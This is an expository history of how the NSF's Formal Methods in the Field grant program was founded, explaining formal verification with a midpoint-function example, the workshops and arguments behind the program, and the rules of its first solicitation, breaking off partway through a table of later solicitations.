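# The founding of the National Science Foundation's Formal Methods in the Field program

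## Formal methods and how NSF funds computing research

Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) was a grant program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US federal agency for basic research. It funded researchers in formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques for designing and checking computer systems, to work with researchers in other areas of computing. Three divisions of NSF's computing directorate ran the program, which opened in 2018. The first call for proposals, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* (NSF 18-536), had a deadline of May 8 that year. The last solicitation, which has the same title and is now archived, listed deadlines up to February 17, 2026.

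### A small function and its proof

*Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) defines formal methods as approaches that use logical or mathematical descriptions of computing systems to draw reliable conclusions about how those systems behave.

Many programs need the midpoint of two whole numbers, for instance to search a sorted list by halving it again and again. The obvious code adds the two numbers, divides by two and drops any fraction:

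`midpoint(lo, hi) = floor((lo + hi) / 2)`

A programmer would normally test this. The inputs 2 and 8 give 5, the inputs 3 and 4 give 3, and two zeros give 0. These results are correct, but they cover only three cases. If both numbers can be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary 32-bit signed integer can hold, there are about 2.3 billion billion pairs in which lo is no larger than hi. A computer running a billion tests a second would take about 73 years to test them all.

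A proof covers all the pairs at once, but it first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the function must do. One possible specification is that whenever lo ≤ hi, the result m satisfies lo ≤ m ≤ hi. Since lo ≤ hi, the sum lo + hi is at least twice lo and at most twice hi, so half of it lies between lo and hi. Rounding down keeps the result at or below hi, and cannot take it below lo because lo is itself a whole number. This argument is an example of verification, because it shows that the function meets its specification for every pair, including untested ones.

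For larger programs, researchers leave much of the work to software. With a theorem prover, a person writes the proof and the machine checks every step. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for an input that breaks the specification, and either finds one, establishes that none exists, or runs out of time. A model checker searches the states that a model of the system can reach for one that violates the specification.

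In synthesis, by contrast, the user supplies the specification and a tool searches for a program that meets it. Given the specification above, such a tool could produce a function that ignores hi and always returns lo. That function satisfies lo ≤ m ≤ hi for every pair, so a proof of its correctness would be valid, but it is useless for finding a midpoint. The fault is in the specification, which never required the result to be in the middle. Adding the condition that the distances from lo to m and from m to hi differ by at most one fixes it.

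A false assumption in the model can be harder to spot. The proof above assumes that whole numbers have no upper limit, but a 32-bit machine has one. Take lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000. Their sum, 3,500,000,000, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and on typical hardware it wraps around to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not between lo and hi. Every step of the proof was sound, but its model of the program left out the machine's limit on the size of integers.

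Chong and colleagues make the same point about security, that formal methods can rule out only gaps that the model can express. They add that failures often come from mismatches between adjacent layers of a system, when the lower layer breaks an assumption built into the layer above. In the midpoint example, the lower layer is the processor's arithmetic. They still count explicit assumptions as an advantage of formal methods, because an analyst then knows what to check about the real system. In this example, the analyst would check whether lo + hi always fits.

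A programmer can also avoid the problem by deriving the function from its specification, which requires the result to be lo plus a distance from 0 to hi − lo, inclusive. Half of hi − lo, rounded down, meets this requirement and puts the result in the middle. The code becomes `lo + floor((hi - lo) / 2)`. If the inputs are not negative, no intermediate value exceeds hi, so every value also fits in the machine. A program is correct by construction when each step of its derivation is chosen so that the specification holds. The term also covers programs that a synthesis tool delivers together with a proof. NSF made correct-by-construction systems the stated goal of FMitF.

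None of this is difficult for a midpoint function, but specifying what an operating system or a network protocol must do takes someone who knows how it behaves in practice, and that person may never have used a theorem prover. Amla (2019), in *Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation*, lists domain expertise among the key factors in using formal methods at scale, along with automation, performance, usability and designing for correctness from the start. Nina Amla was an NSF program director, and her talk also describes where formal-methods researchers could apply for funding.

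### How a proposal becomes a grant

Each NSF directorate covers a broad field such as biology or engineering, and its divisions cover narrower ones. FMitF belonged to the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE). In 2018 CISE had an Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (OAC) and three divisions: Computing and Communication Foundations (CCF), Computer and Network Systems (CNS), and Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS).

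NSF invited proposals for programs like FMitF through solicitations, which are formal calls numbered by year. Each solicitation gives the topic, the size of the grants, who may apply and the deadline. Researchers apply through a university or another eligible non-profit organization. The project's leader is called the principal investigator (PI), and a co-PI shares that role.

The outcome of an FMitF proposal then depended heavily on the program director, whom NSF also calls a program officer. The director managed the review and chose the reviewers, usually three to ten experts from outside NSF, who wrote individual reviews, met as a panel, or did both. Reviewers had to judge every proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. NSF describes both criteria as necessary and neither as sufficient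 alone. FMitF also added its own criteria, as NSF programs may.

The reviewers advised the program director, who decided whether to recommend an award or a rejection to the division director. The division director usually gave the final approval, Eos reported in *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions*. A separate grants office then checked the budget and committed the money. NSF aimed to give applicants an answer within six months.

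The choice of reviewers matters a good deal for a proposal that joins two research areas, because an expert in one area, such as networking, may see little value in a contribution to the other, such as a new logic.

NSF has since replaced CISE's divisions with thematic sections, including one named Software and Systems Foundations, and given program officers more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs (NSF, 2026).

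### Where formal methods already had money

Amla names six programs that supported formal methods in 2019. One was FMitF. The other five all existed before 2018, and four of them matter here. (The fifth, Scalable Parallelism in the Extreme, was for research on parallel computing.)

Researchers with a new proof technique would naturally have applied to Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF), one of CCF's three core programs. NSF's *Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF)* page, archived in November 2008, already lists formal methods among its topics. Under NSF's *Computing and Communication Foundations (CCF)* (2017) solicitation, SHF supported "fundamental research on formal and semi-formal methods" for specifying, developing and verifying software and hardware. NSF wanted model checking, theorem proving and related techniques to become more widely applicable, easier to use and more efficient.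 Small projects could receive up to $500,000 over three years, and medium ones up to $1.2 million over four. The division expected to spend $100 million on 170 to 250 awards across its three core programs, and SHF's share also had to cover computer architecture, high-performance computing and many other topics. Amla's examples of SHF projects include one to solve open problems in mathematics with massively parallel logic solvers and another on compilers for software written in several languages.

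Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) was far larger than FMitF would be. Calvert (2017), in *Toward More Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, put its spending at about $75 million in fiscal year 2016, with some 830 active grants. NSF planned $8 million for FMitF's first competition. SaTC was several years old by then, since NSF's 2014 solicitation, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, replaced an earlier one, NSF 13-578. The program covered security and privacy, drawing on social science, education and mathematics as well as computing.

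NSF's 2017 *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* solicitation had a separate topic for formal methods, which included secure compilation, the verification of cryptographic protocols and "secure-by-construction techniques". NSF said it was especially interested in formal techniques for distributed, operating, networked and hardware systems, which overlap considerably with the areas FMitF would choose a few months later. But a SaTC project had to be about security or privacy. A proof that a mail server keeps its users' messages confidential, one of Amla's examples, plainly qualified, while a proof that a network delivers its packets when nobody is attacking it was a much less obvious fit.

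NSF's first *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* solicitation, with proposals due in February 2009, concerned systems that tightly join computation to physical processes, such as cars that avoid collisions by themselves and robots that perform surgery. The engineering directorate and CISE ran the program together and expected to spend about $30 million on up to 40 awards. Verification mattered because, by NSF's account, certifying such systems had come to take more than half of their total cost. It was also hard, because computer science builds on discrete mathematics and engineering mostly on continuous mathematics. A proof about a braking system, for example, has to handle both the program's separate steps and the smooth motion of the car. NSF therefore called for new algorithms to formally verify the combination of the two. It also wanted CPS to create a new research community, with regular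 meetings of its PIs, and later planned the same for FMitF.

Expeditions in Computing was open to any computing topic but made very few awards. In the first *Expeditions in Computing* solicitation, in 2007, NSF offered up to $2 million a year for five years and expected to make three awards annually. The 2016 solicitation kept the same yearly maximum, with two to four awards in each competition.

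One of these grants went to a formal methods project, DeepSpec, which brought together researchers at MIT, Princeton, Yale and the University of Pennsylvania for five years with $10 million, according to MIT CSAIL's *Team joins $10 million NSF grant to combat software bugs*. The project focused on specifications. In a talk, DeepSpec (2016) said these should be, among other things, "two-sided", meaning that the same specification should bind both the code that implements a component and the code that relies on it. This directly addresses mismatches between layers like the one that broke the midpoint function. The MIT team planned to extend the proofs down to the hardware. Its leader, Adam Chlipala, also hoped for tools that would generate a program from its specification, along with a proof that the program runs correctly on the machine.

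A formal-methods researcher in 2017 had several programs to apply to, but none offered a grant of ordinary size, with no required link to security or physical machinery, that required a formal-methods expert to team up with an expert from another part of computing. SHF came closest. In its 2017 call, NSF encouraged work on "novel synergies" between programming languages and other areas, such as distributed systems, but an SHF team could still consist entirely of formal-methods people. FMitF required the partnership, and at first the partner had to come from computer networks, cyber-human systems, machine learning, or operating and distributed systems. The program's name also had a precedent, as NSF mentioned a related program named Algorithms in the Field in the same SHF call.

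The sample awards in Amla's talk give a rough idea of how the work divided at the time. Of the 39 awards, 21 appear under techniques such as model checking, type systems and synthesis, and FMitF funded none of those. It funded ten of the 18 listed under areas of application, including all six under networking and under operating and distributed systems. Amla picked the awards as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence, and the categories overlap. The theorem-proving awards include a framework for verifying distributed systems, funded through CAREER, NSF's grants for early-career faculty, and the logic-solver awards include an SHF project on verifying large neural networks.

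## The workshops and arguments behind the program

### The argument in the first solicitation

In NSF 18-536, the first FMitF solicitation, NSF explained why it wanted formal-methods researchers to have partners from other areas. The argument has four steps:

1. Critical computing systems are complex and error-prone, and they lack guarantees of correctness and safety.
2. Formal methods have worked in hardware, cyber-physical systems, software development and robotics, so other areas could benefit from them too.
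3. Formal-methods researchers and researchers in those other areas mostly work apart. Many practical systems therefore lack clear design principles, and many formal methods rest on assumptions that no realistic system meets.
4. If the two groups work together continuously, practical problems will inspire new formal methods, and those methods will lead to better systems.

NSF's three references for all of this were two workshops, held in 2012 and 2015, and a 1986 lecture by the computer scientist Robin Milner.

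NSF described no actual failure of a critical system, though few computer scientists would dispute that such failures happen. Chong and colleagues' report on the 2015 workshop gives examples, including FREAK, a flaw that researchers found in 2015 in about a third of the servers using SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic.

NSF also named no project in which formal methods had succeeded, but Chong and colleagues did. Engineers at Amazon Web Services used formal specifications and model checking on S3, the company's widely used storage service. The seL4 project proved that the code of a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine, matches an abstract model of the kernel. Both examples are software, so they are good evidence that the methods can spread beyond hardware.

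The claim that the two groups work apart is more doubtful. Chong and colleagues cite FSCQ, a file system with a proof of correctness, as a success. Its creators included Adam Chlipala, a specialist in formal proof, and Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, who build operating systems. At a 2022 meeting of FMitF grant holders, the organizer, Rajeev Alur, said that formal methods for operating systems, networks and embedded systems had been developing for almost two decades. NSF may have been right that most researchers still worked separately in 2018, but it gave no count of joint papers or grants.

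NSF's complaint about unrealistic assumptions is easier to support. According to Chong and colleagues, most work on verifying operating systems had treated the kernel as if it did one thing at a time, while real kernels run many processes at once. They knew of one exception, a Microsoft project on software for running virtual machines, which stopped before the verification was finished. The complaint about design principles also has support. Hardware designers often worked from a description in English, which left them without a mathematical definition of what the chip should do.

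The program depended on collaboration closing the gap, which NSF itself called a premise. Some cases suggest that it can. Researchers at three institutions found FREAK by building a formally verified implementation of TLS and using it as a reference while they sent other implementations unexpected sequences of messages. Margaret Martonosi, the head of CISE, told NSF's 2022 meeting that she had been a conventional computer architect until a graduate student pointed out what formal methods could do for her research. Their experience is evidence that collaboration can help, but because none of these people needed a grant program that required partners, it is much weaker evidence that a funder can produce such collaboration by requiring it.

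Formal methods faced obstacles besides a lack of partners. Chong and colleagues worried about the effort of writing specifications and proofs, and of redoing the proofs whenever the code changed. The tools were also fragile, and merely renaming variables could make a solver fail. An operating-systems expert can tell a formal-methods team which assumptions are wrong, but can't do much about a fragile solver. Academics and companies also often had little incentive to build verified components.

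### The 2012 workshop

Ranjit Jhala of the University of California, San Diego, and Rupak Majumdar of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems chaired the earlier workshop. According to its website, NSF's *Future Directions for Formal Methods and Its Transition To Practice*, the workshop aimed to identify future directions for research and for moving formal methods into industry. Participants were to write a white paper on medium-term research.

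NSF planned for about 40 invited researchers from universities, companies and government agencies. They had a day and a half, most of it for discussion. On the first afternoon each participant joined an assigned group. In a second round people could switch groups, while the chairs and note-takers stayed behind to pass on what the previous group had concluded. The four discussion areas were:

- new frontiers
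- infrastructure
- education and outreach
- adoption and technology transfer

NSF's workshop site lists 46 participants, including the chairs. They included Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, who had shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, and researchers from Microsoft, Intel, NASA and AT&T. Most of the 46 worked on formal methods or programming languages.

According to NSF's summary, the resulting report concluded that strong, coordinated and strategically chosen priorities in formal methods could change computing for the better. That conclusion could justify almost any program in the subject. Chong and colleagues mention a more specific recommendation, that universities should teach formal methods within existing courses rather than rely on separate ones. Separate courses tend to be electives that few students take.

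The questions the organizers posed beforehand are closer to FMitF's concerns. According to NSF, these included how to apply advances in software verification to new domains, such as medicine and cyber-physical systems, and how to reach practitioners. But the organizers worried about the gap between research laboratories and the tools that working programmers use, whereas FMitF was mainly concerned with a gap between two groups of researchers.

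### The 2015 workshop

Stephen Chong of Harvard and Joshua Guttman of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the non-profit research organization MITRE chaired the second workshop, on formal methods for security. Harvard received the grant that paid for it. According to CPS-VO's *Workshop on Formal Methods for Security (November 2015)*, a summary of the grant on a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, the workshop aimed to identify successes and opportunities and to make people in universities, industry and government aware of them.

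The participants met at the University of Maryland on November 19 and 20, 2015. Chong and colleagues count 37 from academia and industry and seven from government agencies. Eight of them had also been on the 2012 list. They split into four groups, covering hardware architecture, operating systems, distributed systems (including networks) and privacy. The chairs presented their recommendations in June 2016 at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, and the final report is dated August 1, 2016. NSF's solicitation gives the workshop's date as December 2015, apparently by mistake.

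Chong and colleagues based their case on the fact that an attacker needs only one way into a system, while the defender has to block all of them. Fixing known weaknesses one at a time can never guarantee security, but a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They concluded that formal methods are "the only reliable way to achieve security and privacy in computer systems." This goes a little further than the argument allows, since an attacker can do something that the proof's model leaves out. The report gives examples from hardware, where an attacker can measure a chip's power consumption or physically tamper with the chip. Most formal approaches did not model such attacks.

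The participants expected a cycle in which better security attracted investment in tools and better tools made secure systems cheaper to build. The main obstacle they saw was that guarantees for individual components do not guarantee that the whole system is secure. A web service, for instance, may consist of a web server, a database, an application and an operating system. Each could have its own proof, in a different tool and under different assumptions, and interactions between them could still make the service insecure. Chong and colleagues therefore recommended both basic research and applied engineering, along with shared tools and benchmarks. They wanted some researchers to redesign systems from scratch and others to improve existing ones piece by piece.

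They also proposed challenge problems to stimulate research:

- **A verified cryptocurrency wallet.** Guarantees would have to cover the hardware, the operating system and the application that stores and sends the money.
- **Secure messaging over a peer-to-peer network.** Messages would be protected from end to end, across a distributed system.
- **Privacy-preserving tools for scientific discovery.** Medical researchers and social scientists would use them on real data in their daily work.
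- **A verified operating system similar to POSIX.** POSIX is the standard interface between Unix-like operating systems and the programs that run on them. Nobody had yet verified a system with all the services that applications expect, such as a file system and a network stack.
- **A successor to POSIX.** Designers would use the results of the other work to build an operating system with assured security services.

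### How far the workshops explain the program

In a passage about distributed systems, Chong and colleagues wrote that real progress seemed hard "without bridging the gaps between these research communities", meaning systems researchers, formal-methods and programming-languages researchers, and cryptographers. They thought that larger efforts might require "explicit action to build community". FMitF fits that description well, but so would a conference or a summer school. The passage is the closest they came to proposing a grant scheme that pairs two kinds of expert, and no such scheme appears among the 2012 recommendations that they and NSF describe.

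Their specific suggestions for hardware were of that lighter kind. They wanted public collections of real designs and security problems, common benchmarks, and talks by leading researchers from each community at the other's conferences. They also suggested involving industry in an NSF research program that emphasized formal tools for security, possibly as part of SaTC, the existing security program. This would have brought companies into security research, but it would not have required each project to pair a formal-methods expert with an expert from another area of computing.

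The 2015 workshop's agenda only partly matched the fields in FMitF's first solicitation. Both included operating systems, distributed systems and networks. Hardware and privacy were on the agenda but were not fields in the solicitation, and neither was security as a whole, the workshop's subject. NSF did not explain these omissions individually, but it said it wanted areas without established communities applying formal methods, and it listed hardware among the areas where those methods had already succeeded. Security was covered by SaTC, which already funded formal methods. The solicitation's other two fields, machine learning and cyber-human systems (those in which people and computers work closely together), had no session of their own at the workshop.

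The strongest link between the 2015 workshop and FMitF is the NSF officials involved in both. Chong and colleagues thank Nina Amla and Anindya Banerjee of NSF for their advice, and list both as participants, along with Sol Greenspan of NSF. All three were among the seven program directors named in the first FMitF solicitation. Rao Kosaraju, a former director of the CCF division, also attended. At the 2022 meeting Dilma Da Silva, who by then headed CCF, thanked Kosaraju and another former director, Rance Cleveland, for helping to start FMitF. The officials who attended the workshop heard two days of discussion about the need to bring research communities together, two and a half years before the first FMitF deadline. The workshop therefore probably had some influence on FMitF, even though its report recommended nothing like the program's central requirement.

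There may have been other workshops. Martonosi told NSF's 2022 meeting that workshops in 2018 and earlier had helped to set up the program, but she did not name them. In the fall of 2019, more than a year after FMitF's first deadline, a federal subcommittee convened two meetings where experts also discussed what stood in the way of wider use of formal methods. CPS-VO's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes these meetings.

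### Milner's double thesis

NSF wrote that Milner's 1986 lecture, *Is Computing an Experimental Science?*, had inspired FMitF. In what he called a double thesis, Milner held that people who design computing systems need a sound theoretical basis to succeed properly, and that theorists discover which concepts matter only "through protracted exposure to application."

Milner argued that designers need theory and that theorists need to work on practical problems, but not that either guarantees success. A designer with an excellent theory may still build a bad system, and a theorist may spend years on practical problems without finding a useful concept. On this view, theorists cannot simply finish their work and hand it to engineers, because without working on practical problems they would not yet know which concepts matter.

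Milner's own work is a good example. In the 1970s his group at Edinburgh built a theorem prover called LCF. Its users needed a programming language for writing their own proof procedures, and the language had to prevent a faulty procedure from producing a false theorem. The group designed ML, whose type system did this by allowing programs to create theorems only through the approved rules of logic. ML also worked out the types in a program automatically, and the theory behind this became important far beyond theorem proving.

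In that case, however, the theorists and the builders were largely the same people. The double thesis is that theory and application need each other. To conclude from this that a theorist needs a partner, NSF also had to assume that few researchers had both kinds of expertise. That was plausible for areas such as machine learning, where formal methods were new, but less obviously true of operating systems, given projects like FSCQ.

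Milner's thesis helps explain why NSF wanted each FMitF project to advance both formal methods and the area where they were applied, which the workshop reports leave largely unexplained. A program concerned only with safer networks could have paid experts to apply existing techniques. If Milner was right, that would have wasted an opportunity, because the difficulties those experts met would be the best source of new theory. Pavithra Prabhakar, a program director in CCF, told NSF's 2022 meeting that the program was motivated mainly by this two-way relationship. The protracted exposure to applications that Milner called for is harder to arrange. NSF offered grants of up to four years and described systems that are correct by construction as a long-run vision.

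### The link to NSF's Big Ideas

NSF also described FMitF as "strongly aligned" with two of its Big Ideas, long-term priorities it had announced in 2016. These were Harnessing the Data Revolution, which concerned research with large amounts of data, and the Future of Work at the Human-Technology Frontier, which concerned how people would work with new technologies.

NSF did not say what the alignment consisted of, but it probably lies in the choice of areas. Machine learning fits the data revolution, and cyber-human systems fit the human-technology frontier. These were the two areas without a session at the 2015 workshop, so NSF's priorities may have helped put them on the list. NSF also gave a more ordinary reason to include them. It wrote in the same introduction that critical applications increasingly relied on machine learning for important decisions, and that some needed people "in the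 loop".

### An earlier call for partnerships

The idea of mixed teams was not new to CISE. Jeannette Wing, then the head of CISE, called for partnerships of "theoreticians, experimentalists, domain experts" in her slides for a July 2007 talk, *Formal Methods for Software Systems* (Wing 2007). She had done research in formal methods since 1980.

Wing thought verification had produced only "point solutions". Researchers could verify a few safety properties of a single blood infusion pump, or show that a car's adaptive cruise control would not cause a collision. Verifying larger systems, and systems made of many different parts, remained an open problem. Wing wanted verification tools that builders and engineers could run at the push of a button as part of their normal work.

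The slides also list the combinations of expertise Wing had in mind, including systems research with verification. That combination is very close to what FMitF later required for operating systems and networks. Wing's themes also include distributed systems, networked systems and human-computer interfaces, but not machine learning.

The talk was probably not the origin of FMitF, because Wing did not propose a grant program and many of the domain experts in her slides came from outside computing, in fields such as medicine, finance and car manufacturing. If Wing anticipated any program in the slides, it was more likely NSF's program on cyber-physical systems, the first of her themes. That program took its first proposals in February 2009, only 19 months after the talk.

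It is still unclear who first suggested making a partnership compulsory, or whether NSF considered other designs. Neither the solicitation nor the opening remarks at the 2022 meeting describe the agency's internal planning. Da Silva gave the most direct testimony about an individual's role, telling NSF's meeting that Amla had "pioneered all this effort".

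## What the first solicitation asked for

### Formal methods and "the field"

NSF 18-536 defined formal methods as "principled approaches based on mathematics and logic". The definition covered modeling, specification, design, program analysis, verification, synthesis, and approaches based on programming languages. So someone who designs type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs, counted as a formal-methods expert as much as someone who proves theorems about operating systems.

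NSF defined "the field" as areas of computing research that did not yet benefit from "established communities already developing and applying formal methods in their research." It chose four that it thought would gain directly: computer networks, cyber-human systems, machine learning, and operating and distributed systems. It said it might add others in later years if it had the money. Experts from outside computing, such as a doctor on a hospital software project, could join a team but would not count as its field expert.

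### What NSF wanted in each area

In computer networking, NSF sought what it called high-confidence networks. Networks were becoming more complicated and more programmable. In a software-defined network, for instance, a central program decides how the switches forward traffic, which the switches used to work out among themselves. A bug in that program can disrupt the whole network, but researchers can also verify the program. NSF's list of new technologies also included programmable packet processors, software-defined radios and the low-power devices of the Internet of Things. Researchers could work on specifying, designing, synthesizing, configuring or managing networks, at any level from the physical signal upward. Ideally they would prove that the network delivers its service end to end.

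Operating systems and distributed systems shared a heading because both coordinate many concurrent activities. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion, so nobody can check the orders one by one. NSF therefore emphasized modularity and abstraction, which let researchers avoid reasoning about an entire system at once. It wanted formal specifications of how real systems and their interfaces behave, and proofs about performance and resource use as well as proofs that a system computes the right result.

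Cyber-human systems include people, who vary in ability, behavior, context and motivation. NSF's topics included crowdsourcing, citizen science, safety-critical interfaces, and synthesis tools that would help ordinary users write programs. A specification might require, for example, that a nurse can always cancel a dose before an infusion pump delivers it. Researchers can verify that the pump's software meets this requirement, but they would need a model of the nurse to prove anything about whether a tired nurse will notice the cancel button.

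NSF wrote that the complexity of machine learning algorithms and their applications made correctness hard to ensure. It hoped formal verification could provide assurances of safety, correctness and fairness. It also suggested new programming languages and compilers for more robust machine learning, and research on how machine learning and program synthesis could improve each other.

Each of those assurances needs a specification, and NSF did not supply any. A common one for a program f that classifies images is robustness. Given an image x and a small tolerance ε, it requires that

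`f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel`

A proof can show that tiny changes to a picture of a stop sign cannot change an image classifier's answer, but it does not show that the original answer was "stop sign", and no one has a mathematical definition of a stop sign to check it against. Fairness is similarly hard to specify. A specification might require a lending program to treat two applicants alike if they differ only in sex, but a program could satisfy it and still discriminate through a detail correlated with sex, such as occupation.

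NSF later acknowledged the problem by adding in NSF 20-613 that correctness in machine learning was in some cases hard even to characterize. The problem remained in November 2024, when FMitF grant holders met at the University of Iowa. *2024 NSF Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting Breakout Sessions Summary* (Kosaian, Morris and Tinelli, 2025) lists the formal specification of desired properties among the challenges that participants raised about AI.

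### Advances on both sides

A project had to promise strong advances in both formal methods and its chosen field. NSF also wanted general theories and methods, as opposed to solutions for a single problem. It said it would return four kinds of proposal without review:

- those whose advances fell mainly on one side
- those that applied existing formal methods without any new theory drawing on the characteristics of the field
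- those that offered theory without a strong connection to the field, or without a realistic problem
- those in any area other than the four listed

This was stricter than NSF's own account of why collaboration would help, which had presented "novel, unanticipated applications of existing formal methods" as a good outcome the two groups might reach. A team that proposed only such an application would have been out of scope, though a team could still find one during a project that promised new theory.

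The rule was also difficult to apply. NSF staff would have had to judge whether a proposal's advances were "primarily on one side" before any outside expert had read it, which takes more scientific judgment than seeing that a proposal concerns the wrong area. Reviewers then considered much the same question for the proposals that remained.

Applicants also found the balance difficult. In the 2024 sessions on systems and security, according to Kosaian and colleagues, some participants asked how best to balance "FM contributions" and "field contributions" in a proposal. NSF 18-536 gave no ratio. Others discussed whether the program should pay to make formal methods more usable, and one group asked "How to fund the next Dafny?", referring to a programming language with a built-in verifier. Years of work on such a tool can help its users a great deal without producing much new theory or a research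 result in networking, so it fits poorly with a rule that requires both. In the program's second round, NSF created a separate type of grant for tools, but participants still worried about long-term support.

The preference for general theory also had a drawback. A speaker from Amazon Web Services told NSF's 2022 meeting that verification techniques have to exploit the details of a particular domain to work, but that researchers tend to value a technique less if it works in only one domain. The speaker wanted academics to have more incentive to do domain-specific work. NSF partly addressed this by asking for theory that drew on the field's characteristics, but it also wanted the theory to apply beyond the specific problem.

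### The team, the plans and the reviewers

Every proposal had to include a formal-methods expert and an expert in one of the four fields, each serving as PI or co-PI. A single researcher expert in both subjects would have struggled to qualify alone, because the team had to explain the distinct and complementary expertise of its PIs. NSF did not, however, explicitly require the two experts to be different people.

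All senior members needed a primary, full-time research or teaching post at a US university or another eligible non-profit organization. A network engineer employed by a company could not be the field expert, however much they knew about how real networks fail. Each person could join only one proposal, and if someone appeared on two, NSF would accept only the one submitted first. This stopped well-known formal-methods researchers from lending their names to several teams, but it also limited the number of teams that could form if such experts were scarce.

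The collaboration plan was a separate document of up to three pages, and NSF would return any proposal without one. The plan had to describe what each PI brought, how the PIs would work together, and how they would measure success on each side. NSF strongly encouraged them to supervise students and postdoctoral researchers jointly. This is probably the most practical suggestion in the solicitation, since a jointly supervised student has to learn both subjects.

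The main text of each proposal had to include a section titled "Contributions to Formal Methods and the Field" that described the expected advances. Where appropriate, the section also had to include a plan for a proof of concept and a detailed plan for evaluating the method's scope, trade-offs and limitations. For a verified file system, this might mean stating which programs could run on it, how much slower it would be than an ordinary one, and which hardware failures the proof did not cover.

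Reviewers applied three criteria in addition to NSF's usual two:

1. the extent to which the proposal addressed one or more of the four fields
2. the extent to which fundamental contributions to both formal methods and the field were likely
3. the extent to which the collaboration plan met NSF's requirements

Under the third criterion, a team with excellent ideas could be rated lower because its plan for working together was vague. None of the three criteria specific to FMitF concerned whether anyone outside the project, such as a company or a public agency, would use the results. Reviewers could consider that under broader impacts, one of the two usual criteria.

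### Five invented proposals

These imaginary proposals illustrate how the rules would have worked in May 2018.

NSF would have returned a proposal from a networking group that wanted to run an existing verification tool on its university's router configurations. The problem is realistic, since bad settings can send traffic in loops, and the group would probably find some errors, but the proposal contains no new theory. Now suppose the tool is too slow for a large network, and a formal-methods partner proposes to prove that when many routers play the same role, checking one router for each role is enough. That proof would be a theoretical advance that depends on how networks are built, and the proposal could qualify if it also offered something new to networking research.

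If a logician proposed a new logic for concurrent programs and mentioned that it might one day help verify operating systems, the proposal would be out of scope because it lacks a realistic problem. Adding an operating-systems researcher as co-PI would satisfy the rule about expertise but would not change what the project does.

If a formal-methods researcher and a roboticist had proposed to prove that a warehouse robot's controller always stops the robot before it hits a person, NSF would also have returned their proposal without review. The work might well have advanced both subjects, but robotics was not one of the four fields, and NSF had named it as an area where formal methods had already succeeded. The pair would have done better to apply to the Cyber-Physical Systems program.

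A new neural-network verifier, built with a machine-learning researcher, is much closer to what NSF wanted. These verifiers often calculate bounds on a network's output, and they may be unable to prove anything if the bounds are loose. The formal-methods expert might develop a faster way to calculate the bounds, while the machine-learning expert develops a training method that keeps them tight without making the network much less accurate. Each would then have a result in their own field, and the two results would work better together. If the machine-learning researcher only supplied trained networks for testing, nearly all of the advance would be in formal methods, and the project would be out of scope.

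The last team wants to prove that a distributed database resists one particular attack. The project might have qualified in 2018, when the solicitation had no rule against such work. For the next round, NSF excluded work "focused on protecting against specific vulnerabilities or attacks", but accepted security as part of a broader effort to make systems correct and reliable. The change presumably separated FMitF more clearly from Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, NSF's security program, but participants in 2024 still had questions about how the two programs differed.

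### Did the fields lack formal-methods communities?

NSF's choice of fields depended on the claim that researchers in these areas did not already have established communities using formal methods. The claim is hard to accept for operating systems, given seL4 and FSCQ. At NSF's 2022 meeting, Rajeev Alur mentioned almost two decades of work on networks and on operating and distributed systems, two of the original four fields. That work would have begun roughly 15 years before FMitF opened. Alur described machine learning and human-centered computing as newly emerging areas, which supports NSF's claim about the other two.

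At the same meeting, Nikolaj Bjørner of Microsoft Research said that the company had invested in network verification for the past decade and that one of its tools ran daily checks on hundreds of thousands of routers. NSF's grant holders in computer systems and networking also held a session on formal verification at their 2019 meeting. The session's slides (Kapritsos and Varela, 2019, in *NSF CSR/NeTS 2019 Joint PI meeting*) list two future directions: making formal methods accessible to ordinary developers through automation and scalability, and making proofs modular enough to reuse across layers. Some systems and networking researchers were clearly interested by then, though a single session does not show that there was an established community.

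The grant holders who discussed networks in 2024 thought FMitF was useful for connecting networking and formal methods. Kosaian and colleagues write that these communities "are perhaps currently seen as being somewhat separate." Some participants questioned whether networking researchers were interested in formal methods, and participants in one of the two networks sessions noted that no core networking researchers were present. As grant holders, they had a reason to say the program was still needed. But the absence of those researchers is harder to dismiss, because the rules then in force required each research project to send a field expert to the meeting.

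There is less evidence for cyber-human systems. CPS-VO's *CAREER* gives the summary of an NSF grant to the University of Virginia that began in 2020. The grant was for formal methods in systems that combine people, computers and machines, such as self-driving cars that sometimes need the driver to intervene. The summary describes this research area as "still in its infancy." This is a related but different subject, and grant summaries tend to stress how new the work is, but the description is consistent with Alur's.

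The accounts of networking are compatible if most of the people verifying networks came from formal methods, because they could work for years without most networking researchers taking up their methods. NSF's claim was therefore reasonable for networks if it meant that formal methods were not yet a normal part of networking research, but doubtful if it meant that hardly anyone was applying them there. The claim was weakest for operating systems, where systems specialists had already helped to produce verified ones. One group also noted in 2024 that formal-methods papers were winning awards at systems and security conferences.

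NSF used the same test to exclude other areas. If operating systems could qualify despite successes like seL4 and FSCQ, it is not obvious why similar successes should have disqualified robotics or hardware.

### How the field widened

NSF changed the list of fields in almost every later solicitation.

| NSF solicitation | First deadline | What counted as the field |
|---|---|---|
| 18-536 | May 8, 2018 | Computer networks, cyber-human systems, machine learning, operating and distributed systems |
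| 18-596 | January 15, 2019 | The same four, plus hybrid and dynamical systems |
| 19-613 | January 22, 2020 | Embedded systems in place of hybrid and dynamical systems |
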